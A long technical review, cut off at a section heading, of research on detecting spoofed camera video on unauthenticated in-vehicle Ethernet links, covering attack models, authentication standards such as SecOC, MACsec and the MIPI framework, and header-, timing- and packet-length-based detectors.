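# Detecting manipulated camera data inside vehicles without cryptographic authentication

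## How does camera data reach the driver-assistance controller, and how can it be falsified on the way?

Many modern cars have a driver-assistance controller, a computer that interprets data from cameras and other sensors and then warns the driver, steers or brakes. In a growing number of designs, the cameras send images to the controller over Ethernet, the kind of network that also links office computers. Some of these links have no authentication, meaning no cryptographic proof that the data came from the expected sender and wasn't changed on the way. An attacker who takes over another computer on the same network may be able to insert false images into the video, and the controller will process them like any others.

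Researchers have built systems that try to detect manipulated camera data without cryptography. Some examine the network traffic, some examine the images, and some check whether the camera data matches data from radar or another sensor. A few change a camera setting and check that the images change accordingly. Following a single image from the sensor to the controller shows what information these systems can use.

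### From the sensor to the controller

*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) describes the path from camera to controller in unusual detail. The test car is a Kia Niro with cameras, radars and LIDAR, which measures distance with laser light. The sensors send their data to an Ethernet switch, which forwards each packet, or unit of network data, towards its destination. A PC connected to the switch runs experimental driver-assistance software and acts as the controller.

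The front camera's sensor is 1936 pixels wide and 1216 high. Each pixel sits under a red, green or blue filter and produces one byte, a single brightness value. Software at the receiving end works out the full colours from neighbouring pixels. A complete image, or frame, is therefore 2,354,176 bytes, which the camera sends uncompressed. Because a frame is far too large for one packet, the camera splits it, in row order, into packets of 9,000 bytes, including a 50-byte header that holds addresses and numbering. Each packet has room for about 4.6 rows, so a frame takes about 263 packets.

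In GigE Vision, a standard for sending video over Ethernet, each frame begins with a packet that carries its width, height, number and timestamp, and ends with a closing packet. The packets in between carry the image rows, along with the frame number and their own packet number, so the receiver can put the rows back in order. The standard also defines a separate control channel, which the receiver uses to adjust the camera's exposure time, image size and other settings.

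Camera data moved to Ethernet because of its volume. At 20 frames a second, this one camera would produce about 377 million bits a second. *Field Testing and Detection of Camera Interference for Autonomous Driving* (Park and Kim, 2024) gives a limit of 1 million bits a second for the CAN bus, the older network over which a car's control units exchange short messages. A single frame from the Kia would take about 19 seconds to cross the CAN bus.

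The Kia is a clean example more than a typical one, because production cars carry camera data in different ways. *AEVisionLab*, by Yeo, Garbelini and colleagues, traces the all-round-view system of a BMW 3 Series (the G20 generation). Each of its four cameras has its own 100-megabit link to a camera controller, which sends the data through a gateway computer to the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen. These cameras compress each picture before sending it, and they use AVTP, another protocol for carrying video over Ethernet. The Genesis G80 in Park and Kim's experiment compresses its video with H.264, a format also used for online video. Not every camera uses Ethernet yet. Electronic Specifier's *Extending Ethernet to the Edge of software-defined vehicles* describes the next phase as a network that includes all of a car's high-data-rate devices.

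### An attacker on the network

Peri and Wool consider an attacker who wants to stop a car gently, without crashing it, in order to steal it or rob its cargo. Doing this by sending commands over the CAN bus is difficult because modern cars put a filtering gateway in front of that bus, and because stopping a moving car safely takes a close understanding of its brakes, gears and engine. Falsifying the video avoids both problems. If the controller receives a picture of a stop sign or a red light, the car's own software handles the stop.

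Peri and Wool assume that the attacker already controls one other computer on the vehicle's Ethernet, and cite earlier attacks on infotainment systems and wireless connections as ways this might happen. From that computer, the attacker can intercept and alter the video travelling from the camera to the controller. The camera and controller share no secret that would prevent this. The attacker never touches the car, places nothing at the roadside and cannot reach the CAN bus.

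The model also assumes two limits on the attacker, and much of the detectors' reported success depends on them. First, the attacker is too slow to capture, alter and forward the current frame in time, and so must prepare material beforehand or use content from the previous frame. Second, the attacker has access to the video channel but not the control channel, and so cannot see which settings the controller has requested. Neither assumption is based on measurement, and the second is somewhat at odds with the team's own prototype, which pauses the camera over the control channel.

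Peri and Wool also assume that the other sensors will not override the camera, since many systems respond to a confident detection from a single sensor. This is a substantial assumption, which they base on earlier work and did not test in the Kia.

Peri and Wool estimate that a thief would have to keep the controller recognising the false sign for 2.58 to 5.25 seconds before the car came to a stop, or 52 to 105 consecutive frames at 20 frames a second. A detector can therefore miss a few false frames and still be useful, provided it raises the alarm early in that sequence.

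### What the controller receives

In full-frame injection, the attacker sends the controller a complete picture while the real camera sends nothing. The attacker also sends the opening and closing packets, and so has to get the frame's number, timestamp and dimensions right. In the Kia experiment, the false picture was a photograph of a different street containing a stop sign. In the resulting video, the scene jumps to another place and later jumps back.

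Stripe injection leaves most of the frame unchanged. The attacker sends a run of packets containing false rows under the current frame's number, and the controller combines them with the camera's own packets into a live road scene with a false horizontal band. Peri and Wool's sign detector reliably recognised a stop sign in a band of 135 rows, about 11 per cent of the picture's height, and a red light in a band of 65 rows. These bands take up about 30 and 15 of the frame's 263 packets, respectively. The frame's first packet, with its number and timestamp, still comes from the camera.

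Patch injection reduces the false region to the sign itself. The controller again receives a band of substituted packets, but this band copies the same rows from the previous genuine frame, with a small sign pasted in. At 20 frames a second, the copy is a twentieth of a second old. A car in town traffic moves less than a metre in that time, so the background matches almost perfectly and a detector has very little to find except the sign.

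In a replay attack, the attacker sends the controller packets or whole frames that the camera recorded earlier, such as an empty road from a minute ago, without having to forge an image. Patch injection also involves some replay, because everything around the pasted sign comes from the previous frame.

These four do not exhaust the possibilities. Some of the experiments below delayed genuine video, or delivered one camera's video where another's belonged.

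### Link, lens and sensor

The falsification described so far happens on the link, but a picture can also be false before the camera sends it.

The simplest way to falsify camera data is to put something in front of the lens, such as a doctored sign, a sticker or a projected image. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) reviewed 71 papers on deceiving the sensors of cars, drones and other robots. All the camera attacks they classified use stickers or projected light. They excluded attacks on in-vehicle networks because these do not target the sensors. A later survey, also titled *SoK* (2025), lists printed patches, projectors and infrared light as attack methods.

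Other attacks disturb the sensor's electronics. In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) aimed radio-frequency signals at cameras with CCD sensors, which are now used mainly in professional and scientific equipment. In a CCD camera, the pixel values leave the sensor one after another as an electrical signal, and the circuit that carries them to the digitiser can act as an antenna. By shaping the radio signal suitably, an attacker can therefore add brightness or colour at chosen places in the picture.

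The effect appeared on all 15 cameras the team tried. In one test, the team injected cars and people into 60 dark scenes, and three object-recognition programs detected them between 96 and 100 per cent of the time. However, the antenna was only 7 centimetres from the camera in the case studies and no more than 60 centimetres away in the distance test. The team also saw nothing similar in cameras with CMOS sensors, which dominate the consumer market. Interference can still put coloured strips across a CMOS camera's pictures, but a convincing false object is much harder to produce.

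In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to disturb the image signal during transmission inside the camera system, and produced glitches of chosen position and width on eight off-the-shelf systems. This is a borderline case because the attack alters the signal in transmission but before it enters the vehicle's network, so the false picture would reach the switch in regular packets.

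*AD²* (2026) classifies attacks differently, separating digital attacks, physical objects in the scene and interference with hardware. Its digital class covers any direct change to the input image, whether on a cable or inside the computer that runs the driving software. But where the change happens matters greatly for detection. Authentication on the link would expose a stripe or a patch, because the substituted packets would lack a valid proof. It would not expose a projected stop sign, which the camera really did record, or GhostShot, which alters the picture before it becomes digital data. A detector that reads only packet headers would also miss both.

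### What the experiments have demonstrated

On the Kia, Peri and Wool got false stop signs and red lights into the video that reached the PC, but the car did not brake for them. As a substitute for the car's response, they ran MobileNetV3, a general-purpose object-recognition network, on the frames and noted where it found a sign. They injected full frames live during the road tests and added the stripes and patches to the recordings afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that the video path accepted false packets and that recognition software could recognize the sign in them, but how a controller would respond has to be inferred.

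Park and Kim experimented on a Genesis G80 and describe their study as the first of its kind on a commercial vehicle with automotive Ethernet. They wired test equipment into the car's network and sent the left-hand camera's video to the display that should have shown only the front camera. The picture on the infotainment screen broke down. Each packet held real camera data recorded moments before, but half of the data came from the wrong camera. They recorded about 30 minutes of normal driving (6.3 million packets) and about 30 minutes under attack (5.5 million) to train a detector that examines packet lengths.

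Park and Kim's threat model concerns the autonomous-driving module, but they demonstrate the attack only on the screen. They argue that the module receives its images the same way, through a switch that sends one stream to several recipients, so the same attack would disturb it too. The manipulated video would plausibly reach the module, but it is unclear how the module would respond to a jumble of images from two cameras. It might well reject the video as faulty, which would be a nuisance but very different from stopping for an imaginary sign.

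Yeo and colleagues bought the BMW parts (four cameras, the camera controller, the gateway and the head unit) and assembled them on a bench for about 8,000 dollars. They could alter, delay or replace a camera's video in real time by routing its link through a workstation. This casts some doubt on Peri and Wool's assumption that an attacker is too slow to alter the current frame, although doing so is easier from a workstation spliced into the cable than from a hijacked computer elsewhere in the car. The system on the bench gives the driver an all-round view but does not brake the car.

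The best measurements of how false images affect steering come from small robots. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used two research vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, that follow a track at walking pace using one camera and a neural network. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack, with ten runs for each kind of attack. The main figures come from the Yahboom and show how far the steering value strayed from its normal average, on the robot's own scale.

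Undisturbed driving gave a deviation of 0.018. Adding noise to the images raised it to 0.196, and replacing them with a synthetic road picture raised it to 0.342. Projecting false lane lines, an attack on the lens, gave 0.274. The uncertainty ranges for the projector and the synthetic picture overlap, so it is unclear which did more harm. The frame rate hardly changed in any of these cases, so false images would be hard to detect by looking for a slowdown.

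Nguyen and colleagues made most of these changes in the robot's own software, between the camera and the neural network. Their figures therefore measure the effect of a false image once it has arrived, and are weak evidence about how easily it could arrive over a network. They also acknowledge that their tests included no defence and no second sensor that could contradict the camera, and that they did not measure lane departures or collisions.

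None of these experiments made a production driver-assistance system brake, steer or warn because of an image falsified on its network link. The closest test on a commercial product is a 2021 experiment, cited by Peri and Wool, in which Ben Nassi and colleagues used a projector to spoof a Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance unit on general sale, through its camera lens. Yeo and colleagues point out that testing a complete driver-assistance system requires knowledge that manufacturers keep to themselves. The lack of a demonstration may therefore have more to do with limited access than with safety.

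### How to read a detector's results

Most detectors reduce each item they examine to a score, for instance how much a frame differs from the one before. The designer picks a threshold, and the detector flags every item that scores above it. Suppose that a test uses 1,000 genuine frames and 100 manipulated ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine frames | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
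| Manipulated frames | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine frames that the detector flags, here 40 in 1,000, or 4 per cent. The miss rate is the share of manipulated frames that it fails to flag, here 10 per cent. Many papers instead give recall, the share of manipulated frames that it flags, here 90 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged frames that were in fact manipulated, here 90 of 130, or 69 per cent. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.78.

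Precision and F1 depend on the share of manipulated frames in the test set. If the same detector processes 100,000 genuine frames and the same 100 manipulated ones at the same threshold, it raises about 4,000 false alarms. Precision drops to about 2 per cent, although the false-alarm rate and the miss rate have not changed. Test sets often contain nearly as much manipulated data as genuine data, but manipulated data is presumably much rarer on the road.

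Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. AUC, the "area under the curve", summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated frame scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but a car has to run at one threshold, and even a detector with an AUC of 0.99 may have no threshold at which both kinds of error are tolerable.

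The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on the unit being scored. Peri and Wool score pairs of consecutive frames, while Park and Kim score runs of 255 packets. At 20 frames a second, a rate of 1 per cent per frame means a false alarm every five seconds on average, whereas 1 per cent per half-hour drive means one every 50 hours of driving.

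## Why do some camera links lack authentication, and where does a detector go instead?

An authenticated link would let the controller reject most of the false packets described so far without analysing traffic or pictures. The cryptography is decades old, but common standards for applying it to vehicle cameras are much newer, and many cars were designed before those standards existed.

### How a tag protects a frame

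The usual tool is a message authentication code, a short string of bits (a "tag") that only the holder of a secret key can compute. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), from an industry body that standardises vehicle software, sets out one version, known as SecOC. Applied to camera data, it would work as follows:

1. The camera and the controller hold the same secret key, of at least 128 bits.
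2. The camera takes the image data, adds a 16-bit identifier and the current value of a counter, and feeds all of this into an algorithm together with the key. The output is the tag.
3. The camera sends the data with the tag, usually along with the last few bits of the counter, and then increases the counter.
4. The controller works out which counter value to expect, computes its own tag from the data it received, and compares the two tags.
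5. If they match, the controller accepts the data. If they don't, it may try again with the next valid counter value, and after a set number of failures it discards the data.

An attacker who changes even one pixel needs a new tag, and can't compute it without the key. The counter lets the controller detect replayed packets. Suppose the camera sends a picture of an empty road when the counter is at 5,000, and an attacker resends the same packets when the controller expects 6,200. The old tag was computed with 5,000, so it doesn't match the one the controller computes with 6,200. Changing the counter in the packet doesn't help, because the tag covers the counter as well.

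Tags can be shortened to save space. One standard SecOC setting sends only 24 bits of the tag, which a random guess would match about once in 16.8 million tries. AUTOSAR notes that the US standards agency NIST considers 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing. Short tags make sense for messages of a few bytes, but a camera doesn't need them, because a full 128-bit tag on each of the Kia's 9,000-byte packets would add less than 0.2 per cent to the traffic. Computation is the harder part, since the camera and the controller would each have to run the entire video stream through the algorithm.

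### The standards available for vehicles

SecOC is the most established option. Manufacturers have used it for over a decade in hundreds of millions of systems, according to *Beyond Ethernet* (Wiemer, Mutter and colleagues, 2025). It runs mostly in software, which Wiemer and colleagues see as a limit on its use as bandwidth grows. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (Wiemer and Wagner, 2026) adds that the configuration work grows with the number of protected signals, and that manufacturers are close to the limit of what they can maintain by hand. Bandwidth matters far more than configuration for cameras, because a camera produces a huge amount of data but very few separate signals.

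MACsec works lower down, in the network hardware, and adds a tag to each packet sent between two directly connected devices. The devices use a long-lived key to agree on short-lived ones, which then protect the traffic. The OPEN Alliance, an industry group for automotive Ethernet, completed version 1.0 of a common MACsec profile for cars in May 2025. Its *Automotive MACsec Specification* (2025) removes features that cars don't need, partly to reduce hardware cost, and allows a link to check packets without encrypting them. In September 2026, Wiemer and Wagner described MACsec with factory-installed keys as already on its way into production vehicles. The supporting software standards are still changing, and AUTOSAR's *Specification of MACsec Key Agreement* (2025) gained new requirements and interfaces in November 2025.

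MACsec protects each link separately, which is a serious limitation for cameras. As AUTOSAR's *Explanation of MACsec and MKA Protocols implementation and configuration guidelines* (2025) describes, two devices with a switch between them need two protected channels. In the Kia, one would run from the camera to the switch and another from the switch to the controller. The switch would check each packet as it arrived and put a new tag on it for the second link. This would block an unknown device plugged into a cable. But Peri and Wool's attacker has taken over a legitimate computer on the network, which would have a valid key for its own link. The switch could accept a false image from that computer and forward the image to the controller with a valid tag.

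To stop this, the switch also needs rules about which device may send what. Wiemer and Wagner count such rules as part of the protection, alongside MACsec, but the rules don't require cryptography. In *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles*, Häckel, Meyer and colleagues (2023) built a prototype car whose two switches had 39 and 43 fixed rules. Each rule matched a packet's addresses and the socket on the switch where it arrived. Because the addresses in a car rarely change, rules like these make it hard for one computer to pose as another. They would hinder Peri and Wool's attack even on a link with no authentication, but they can't stop false data from a device that is allowed to send it.

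IPsec and TLS can protect data all the way from the camera to the controller, so the switch doesn't need the keys. IPsec protects traffic between network addresses, and AUTOSAR has requirements for its use inside vehicles. TLS protects a connection between two programs and normally relies on a transport protocol that resends lost data. GigE Vision uses UDP, which doesn't resend lost data, so a GigE Vision camera would need DTLS, the UDP variant of TLS. Renesas' *Automotive MACsec Introduction* (2025) places TLS, DTLS and SecOC at the upper layers of the network, IPsec below them, and MACsec at the level of the individual link.

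The option designed specifically for cameras comes from the MIPI Alliance, whose CSI-2 interface connects image sensors to processors. The alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* adds an authentication tag to the data in the sensor chip and checks it in the processor chip, so no switch or bridge between them can alter the image unnoticed. Sensors with limited hardware can use a set of algorithms that checks the data without encrypting it, while sensors with dedicated security circuits can use another set. The designer can send a tag with every message or once per frame, and can protect all, part or none of the frame.

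MIPI Alliance released its security framework for image sensor data in October 2024 (Gopal, 2024, *MIPI Alliance releases security framework for image sensor data protection*). Before that, the alliance's *MIPI CSE*, which specifies extra services for CSI-2, covered functional safety in its first version and added security only in its second. *What's New in MIPI Security*, also from the alliance, reports that protection for the channel that carries camera settings followed in December 2025 and that further updates are planned for 2026. Only alliance members can obtain the specifications.

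It was possible to authenticate camera data well before 2024, at least for a manufacturer willing to ask for it. The sensor manufacturer onsemi (2023) began to build security features into selected driver-assistance sensors in 2018. These sensors can prove to the controller that they are genuine, and they add a tag to the video. *Understanding the Need for Cyber-Secure Image Sensors in ADAS*, written for onsemi by Rota (2023), explains that the work began with requests from early customers.

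### Why a link may have none of these

In experiments, the BMW parts and the Genesis both accepted video that had been altered or sent to the wrong place, which shows that authentication is missing in some commercial equipment. It is unclear why manufacturers left these links without it. The standards and engineering papers give several general reasons, some better supported than others.

The best-documented reason is the age of the equipment. AUTOSAR requires a SecOC module in both the sender and the receiver, so updating only the controller can't authenticate data from a camera that can't compute a tag. AUTOSAR's MACsec guidelines also require units with MACsec to work in vehicles where the units they communicate with lack it, presumably because manufacturers expect to mix old and new parts. Wiemer and Wagner assume that cars stay in service for more than 15 years, so a car sold in 2023,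 before the MIPI framework or the automotive MACsec profile came out, could still be on the road in 2038.

A car can support a security standard without using it on the camera link. Standards have legitimate options for reducing or removing protection. The MACsec guidelines let a manufacturer exempt chosen types of traffic from protection, the lowest MIPI setting applies no integrity check, and SecOC has an optional override that accepts messages with incorrect tags.

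Key management is also a well-documented difficulty. Wiemer and Wagner explain that, under the current MACsec profile, a key normally lasts as long as the unit that holds it. Changing the key takes a software reinstallation or a workshop visit, and there is no standard way to revoke it. *Security in Automotive Networks* warned in 2017 that a leaked key could expose a vehicle for its whole life, or possibly an entire fleet. This evidence shows that keys are troublesome to manage, but it doesn't establish that a manufacturer left a camera unprotected because of them.

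Cost is a weaker explanation. *Automotive Cybersecurity* (2019) lists limited computing power, limited memory and pressure on component prices as reasons why cryptography "might be not fully implementable" in a car. But *Security in Automotive Networks* (2017) observed that many vehicle microcontrollers were available with security hardware for only a small difference in price. Neither gives a figure for a camera. MIPI Alliance says designers have to balance security against processing, heat and power consumption in the sensor. Its lighter set of algorithms suggests that these constraints are real for at least some sensors, though how much money they amount to is unknown.

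Authentication can delay video at start-up, while the devices authenticate each other and agree on keys, and can also delay each packet once the video is running. The start-up delay has clearly influenced the standards. AUTOSAR bases its MACsec guidelines on pre-installed keys because they allow a much faster start-up than the alternative, and MIPI Alliance is developing a mode with half as many handshake operations before secure video can begin. There is less support for objecting to the delay to each packet. *Security in Automotive Networks* cites a 2014 design that built encryption into the network controller with no effect on latency, although it needed non-standard hardware. Software on a small processor could be much slower.

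Authentication could also make cameras harder to replace. If the factory installs the keys, a garage that fits a new camera needs an authorised way to give it one. This is more an inference from how the keys work than a documented reason for leaving authentication out. onsemi presents the need for a key as an advantage, because the controller can refuse a counterfeit camera that performs badly in the dark. Peri and Wool say their own detectors could be added to a car as an aftermarket component, but they didn't test this on a production vehicle.

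Regulation is pushing manufacturers toward stronger security. UN Regulation 155 requires them to run a cybersecurity management system and, according to Rota, has been binding for new vehicle types in participating countries since July 2022. Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2024), in *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements*, argue that it extends to camera systems. But a management system is a process for handling risk, which leaves room for different technical solutions.

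### Is authentication really the more complex choice?

Peri and Wool concede that an authenticated channel, such as TLS or IPsec, would be a more comprehensive defence than theirs, but argue that it would also be "significantly more complex". They offer no measurements of either.

Cryptographic authentication protects the camera link comprehensively. If each frame carries a tag from the camera to the controller, the controller can reject full-frame, stripe and patch injection, as well as replay. Knowing how the method works doesn't help the attacker. A detector, however, has to recognise signs of manipulation, which a careful attacker can try to avoid leaving.

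Whether a detector is simpler than authentication depends on the car. Peri and Wool set out to protect a vehicle using its existing camera and software. Adding authentication to that vehicle would require new software and possibly new hardware at both ends of the camera link, a way to install keys, and enough computing power to tag every packet. A detector is plausibly much simpler, particularly if it only reads packet headers.

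Detectors compare less favourably with authentication in a new design. MACsec in hardware takes the work off the main processor, and AUTOSAR describes it as fully transparent to applications using the network. The MIPI framework is closer still to what a camera needs, though it protects CSI-2 data and the Kia's camera sends GigE Vision. Both standards appeared after Peri and Wool's road tests in May and June 2024, and their comparison covers neither. Detectors also add complexity, because someone has to choose thresholds, deal with false alarms and keep the detector working as the camera's software changes. I would not be surprised if a manufacturer starting from scratch found authentication easier.

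### What a valid tag leaves open

A tag authenticates the sender and shows that the data has not changed since it was sent, but not that the image is true. A camera therefore computes a correct tag for a false image if its lens or sensor is deceived or if an attacker controls its software. Wiemer and Wagner describe the underlying limitation in the current MACsec profile, which identifies a device solely by its possession of the key.

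Sharing a key among several receivers creates another weakness. In many cars more than one computer uses the same camera, and the Genesis switch sends one stream to several recipients. If they all hold the key that checks the tag, any of them can also produce a tag, so an attacker who controls one recipient could pose as the camera to the others. Cena, Seno and Scanzio identify this weakness in MACsec in *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025). Digital signatures would fix it, because only the camera would hold the signing key. SecOC permits them, but Cena and colleagues consider such cryptography unsuitable for small computers with strict deadlines. They favour schemes based on TESLA, a protocol in which the sender reveals each key only after the packets it protects have arrived, when it is too late to forge them.

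Authentication also can't guarantee delivery, since an attacker in the path can still drop packets. A simple counter proves the order of the frames but not their age. If an attacker delayed the entire stream by half a second from the start, each frame would still arrive with the next expected number. A timestamp, which SecOC allows in place of the counter, would reveal the delay if the sender's and receiver's clocks agreed.

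A detector therefore has some use even on an authenticated link, mainly against attacks that manipulate the light entering the lens or compromise the camera itself. It must examine the images or compare them with data from other sensors, because the packets would be genuine.

### Beside the controller or in front of it

Peri and Wool allow for placing the detector in either of two positions on the network. A detector in parallel with the controller receives a copy of the camera's packets while the originals go straight to the controller. A detector in front of the controller receives the originals and either passes them on or blocks them. They don't report the delay or the risk of failure for either arrangement.

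Häckel and colleagues used the parallel position in a prototype car they built from a Seat Ateca. Its two switches sent copies of their traffic to two detectors, which together could observe every route through the network. Copying traffic only where the camera joins the network could miss false packets that enter somewhere else. For one video stream from a camera to the infotainment system, the detectors measured packet size and bandwidth every tenth of a second and compared them with learned normal behaviour.

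The team then flooded this stream with 10 million tiny packets over 134 seconds. The detectors couldn't block anything themselves, so they reported to a network controller (a separate computer from the driver-assistance controller), which made both switches stop forwarding the stream. In five trials by Häckel and colleagues, the last attack packet reached its destination 257 to 328 milliseconds after the first. Detection took most of that time, 163 milliseconds on average, while the network controller and the switches took about 15 milliseconds.

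At 20 frames a second, 328 milliseconds is between six and seven frames. Peri and Wool's thief needs at least 52 in a row, so a parallel detector with this response time could act long before the car stopped. A response sent through a remote data centre took 2.2 to 2.7 seconds, or 43 to 54 frames, which leaves little or no time to spare. But a flood of packets is one of the easiest attacks to notice. A detector might take much longer to find a small false sign in an otherwise normal stream, if it found it at all.

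Cutting off the stream also removes the genuine video. The team considered even a few false alarms in eight hours too many for automatic countermeasures, and deciding what a car should do after an alarm is itself difficult. Häckel and colleagues warn that an attacker could overload the network controller, which they describe as a single point of failure. A second controller on standby could address this at extra cost, and the switches' fixed rules can serve as a fallback if the controller fails. If one of the parallel detectors fails, the video continues without that detector's protection.

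A detector placed in front of the receiver can stop the first false frame if it recognises the frame as false, but it adds a delay that depends on what it examines. Over the Kia camera's gigabit connection, a 9,000-byte packet takes about 0.07 milliseconds to arrive and a complete frame takes about 19. A detector that reads only headers could release each packet almost immediately. One that needs the whole picture has to hold the frame for at least 19 milliseconds, plus the time for its analysis. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 26 centimetres in 19 milliseconds, which is tolerable for reading road signs but undesirable in emergency braking.

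The more serious objection to putting a detector in front of the controller is that the detector can fail. The designer must decide beforehand whether a failed detector lets every frame through, which removes the protection, or blocks them all, which leaves the controller without a camera. An attacker might also take over the detector, which is well placed for altering images. A parallel detector seems better against a thief who needs several seconds of false video. The case for a detector in front is stronger where a few false frames could cause harm, for example by making the car brake hard or swerve.

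## What do packet headers, timing and traffic patterns reveal?

A detector doesn't need software for interpreting images to check a packet's header or to record its arrival time, its length and which packets came before it. Because this information doesn't describe the road, it can at best reveal that the packets didn't come from the usual camera in the usual way.

### Fixed rules

The simplest published example is a set of four rules that Peri and Wool wrote for the Kia's camera. The rules need no training data, and all four use the first packet of each frame.

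One rule checks the width, height and colour format given in the first packet of each frame. These values never change in a genuine stream, so a different value triggers an alarm. The test is weak because an attacker can copy the values after observing the stream once, and Peri and Wool point out that other cars of the same model may share them.

Another rule checks the frame number, which rises by one with each frame. After frame 500, the detector expects 501, and a much lower number could mean that someone is replaying old video. The rule accepts a small range of numbers because networks sometimes lose packets. If the first packet of frame 501 is lost, for example, the next number to arrive is 502.

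The remaining rules use the timestamp. At 20 frames a second, the timestamps of consecutive frames received should be 50 milliseconds apart, or 100 milliseconds if one frame between them is missing. Timestamps should also advance at about the same rate as the detector's own clock. An attacker can write any timestamp into a packet, but must also send the packet at the right moment to pass the clock check.

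A receiver could check frame and packet numbers, but GigE Vision doesn't require it to. According to Peri and Wool, the camera manufacturer's Vimba software doesn't check them by default, whereas MATLAB's image acquisition toolbox reports an error if it receives old frames again.

### A stop sign on repeat

Peri and Wool tested the rules on their test car against an attacker of moderate skill. The attacker paused the camera, repeatedly sent the same picture of a stop sign, and then restarted the camera. The false frames had the correct size and colour format, and their frame numbers continued from the camera's last frame. Their timestamps started at zero and rose by 100 milliseconds per frame, which matched the camera's frame rate in this test, but the attacker sent the frames faster than that. The sign-recognition software detected the false sign from roughly frame 50 to 100 and again from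 roughly frame 200 to 250.

The check on size and colour format raised no alarm because the attacker had copied the right values. The frame-number check missed the start of the attack because the first false frame had the number that should have come next. It raised an alarm only at the end of the attack, when the restarted camera's numbers didn't continue from the attacker's.

The check on the interval between timestamps raised an alarm at the start of the attack, when the timestamps jumped to zero, and again at the end, when they jumped back. In between, every interval was the correct 100 milliseconds. Only the comparison with an outside clock detected the false frames in the middle of the attack, because they arrived faster than their timestamps implied.

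The frame-number check also raised a false alarm when the network lost a packet, because the resulting gap in the numbers looked like manipulation. In the same short demonstration, the check gave no warning of the attack until it was over, by which time a car might already have stopped.

This demonstration is nearly all the evidence for the header rules, because Peri and Wool measured false-alarm and miss rates only for detectors that analyse the pictures. It also depended on the attacker starting the timestamps at zero and hurrying the transmission, mistakes that a more careful attacker could avoid. Stripe and patch injection would pass all four rules, since they leave the first packet untouched.

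### Learning from examples of attacks

An engineer writing rules like these has to know which fields matter and how they normally behave. A neural network can instead learn the regularities from a large amount of recorded traffic. In *Convolutional Neural Network-based Intrusion Detection System for AVTP Streams*, Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2021) describe what is, to their knowledge, the first such detector for automotive Ethernet. Several later teams used their recordings.

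The team connected a video source, a receiver and a switch, and sent compressed live video from a USB camera over AVTP. For the attack, they repeatedly replayed the 36 packets of one old frame while the camera continued to transmit. The receiver's screen showed mostly the old picture, somewhat distorted, with traces of the live one.

Each packet had 438 bytes of content, but only the first 58 showed a clear pattern from one packet to the next. Most of these header bytes never changed. One counter rose by 1 per packet and another by 16, and both restarted from zero after reaching their limit. Another eight bytes, at the start of the video data, changed whenever a new frame began. The team found no meaningful pattern in the remaining 380 bytes, which held compressed video.

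A replay leaves traces in the header counters. If the camera's counter has reached 120 and replayed packets starting from 17 alternate with genuine ones, the receiver gets 120, 17, 121, 18, 122. The detector subtracts each value from the next and adds 256 if the result is negative, because a one-byte counter returns to 0 after 255. The differences here are 153, 104, 153, 104, whereas normal traffic would give 1 each time.

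Jeong and colleagues made this subtraction for all 58 bytes and stacked the results for the latest 44 packets into a grid. They fed the grid to a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used to recognise patterns in images, which estimated the probability that the newest packet was injected. The network classified 76 per cent of the test items correctly with 4 packets in the grid and 99.5 per cent with 44. Larger grids brought no further improvement.

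The team trained five versions of the network on recordings made indoors and tested them on recordings made in a moving car. F1 scores ranged from 0.970 to 0.989. The networks missed 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the injected packets, and 2 to 6 per cent of the packets they flagged were genuine.

These are good results, but on an attack that may be easy to detect. Two streams with separate counters were reaching the same receiver, so the counter values jumped whenever one stream interrupted the other. When the replayed packets arrived in a long unbroken run, the counters rose normally again. The team found that the network sometimes classified injected packets as genuine once they filled more than half of the grid. An attacker who silences the camera, as in Peri and Wool's full-frame injection, would presumably produce a similar unbroken run.

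A later comparison also suggests that the attack was easy to detect. In *Enhancing Cybersecurity of Automotive Ethernet Networks with Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, da Luz, de Araujo-Filho and Campelo found that a much simpler method based on decision trees reached an F1 of 0.954 on the same recordings, against 0.981 for the 2021 network. They suggest that the replay "might be simple to detect". They also shrank the network to about a nine-hundredth of its size and still got 0.979.

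Lost packets are also a problem for the 2021 detector, which has to receive the stream continuously. Jeong and colleagues expect gaps in reception to cause many false alarms.

### Packet lengths alone

Park and Kim's detector for the Genesis also learns from examples of attacks, but it uses only the length of each packet. Lengths are informative in this car because its cameras compress their video. A compressed frame varies in size with the scene, and the camera splits large frames into several packets, so some lengths tend to follow others. When packets from the left-hand camera are mixed with those from the front camera, the lengths appear in unusual orders.

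Park and Kim used a recurrent neural network to classify each run of 255 successive packet lengths as normal or as an attack. This type of network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. The detector had an AUC of 0.9982, a false-alarm rate of 1.37 per cent and a miss rate of 1.93 per cent. The paper reports an F1 of 0.998, but its own counts of correct and incorrect classifications give 0.982.

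These figures are hard to interpret because Park and Kim labelled every packet in the attack recording as an attack, including the front camera's genuine packets. In effect, the network learned to distinguish one half-hour drive from another. The most obvious difference is that the attack recording mixes packets from two cameras, and the team's charts clearly show changes in the order of the packet lengths. But video of different roads also compresses differently, which would change the lengths without any attack. A single drive with both normal and manipulated stretches would have been a more convincing test.

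The test may also have been easier than it looks. Each run of 255 lengths shares 254 of them with the next run, and Park and Kim don't say whether they kept runs that overlap with the training data out of the test data. If they split the runs at random, the training data would have included a near-copy of almost every test run.

Park and Kim acknowledge that the method works only with H.264 compression and one particular way of splitting frames into packets. It would have very little information to use in the Kia, where the video is uncompressed and nearly every packet has the same length.

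### Training on normal traffic only

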